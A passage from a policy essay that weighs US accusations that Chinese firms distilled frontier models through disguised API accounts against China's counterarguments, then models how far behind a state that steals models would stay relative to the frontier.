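The American case depends on how the Chinese companies got the outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies sent requests through intermediaries that hid who was asking. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from an American think tank, likewise treats authorisation as the key distinction. On this view, it is wrong to distil another lab's model through thousands of fraudulent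 accounts, even if the training code is identical to what a lab would use to distil its own model legitimately.

The Chinese case also has some merit. Reuters points out that distillation is not illegal, and American companies also train on other developers' models. Thinking Machines, for example, started Inkling's post-training with text from Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published. An API customer who breaks a lab's terms is still using answers the lab chose to sell. That is a lesser wrong than stealing weights that were never for sale, so it is misleading to call both theft.

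But this defence does not cover fraudulent accounts or disguised requests. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that in Chengdu, Chinese officials had seemed willing to act against outright theft, but that by September China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models.

Terms of use are a legal barrier to copying, but a company in another country can often ignore them. American labs can detect suspicious accounts better if they share what they have seen, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited such sharing. Even perfect cooperation would not keep out a copier whose account looked like any other customer's.

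### Keeping up and getting ahead

Suppose a state steals the best model in the world every $T$ months, on the day of its release, and needs $d$ months to put it to use. The model it is using is then between $d$ and $d+T$ months old, with an average age of

$$d+\frac{T}{2}\ \text{months}$$

If a state steals one model a year and takes a month to set up each copy ($d = 1$), its copy will be seven months behind the frontier on average. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were only about four months behind in early 2026, so the stolen copy would be better than them for about three months of each year. With a theft every three months, the copy would never be more than four months behind. Even if the state could steal every new model, it would still be $d$ months behind.

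A state that is content to stay some months behind can avoid most of the barriers to making a frontier model, though it still needs chips and competent engineers. It may not need to steal anything as long as someone keeps publishing good weights, and it always has a stronger model to distil. It can also let the leading labs pay for the failed experiments and wait to see which methods work.

A state that wants to lead loses these advantages as it approaches the frontier. At the frontier, it has no better model to steal or learn from, and no announcement to show that the next idea will work. It then needs an organisation that can choose its own experiments and recover when they fail, as well as the chips to run them.

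Being a few months behind matters little to an agency that uses a copied model to translate documents. But an agency that uses one to look for flaws in other countries' software may find that defenders with a newer model have already fixed the flaws its copy can detect.
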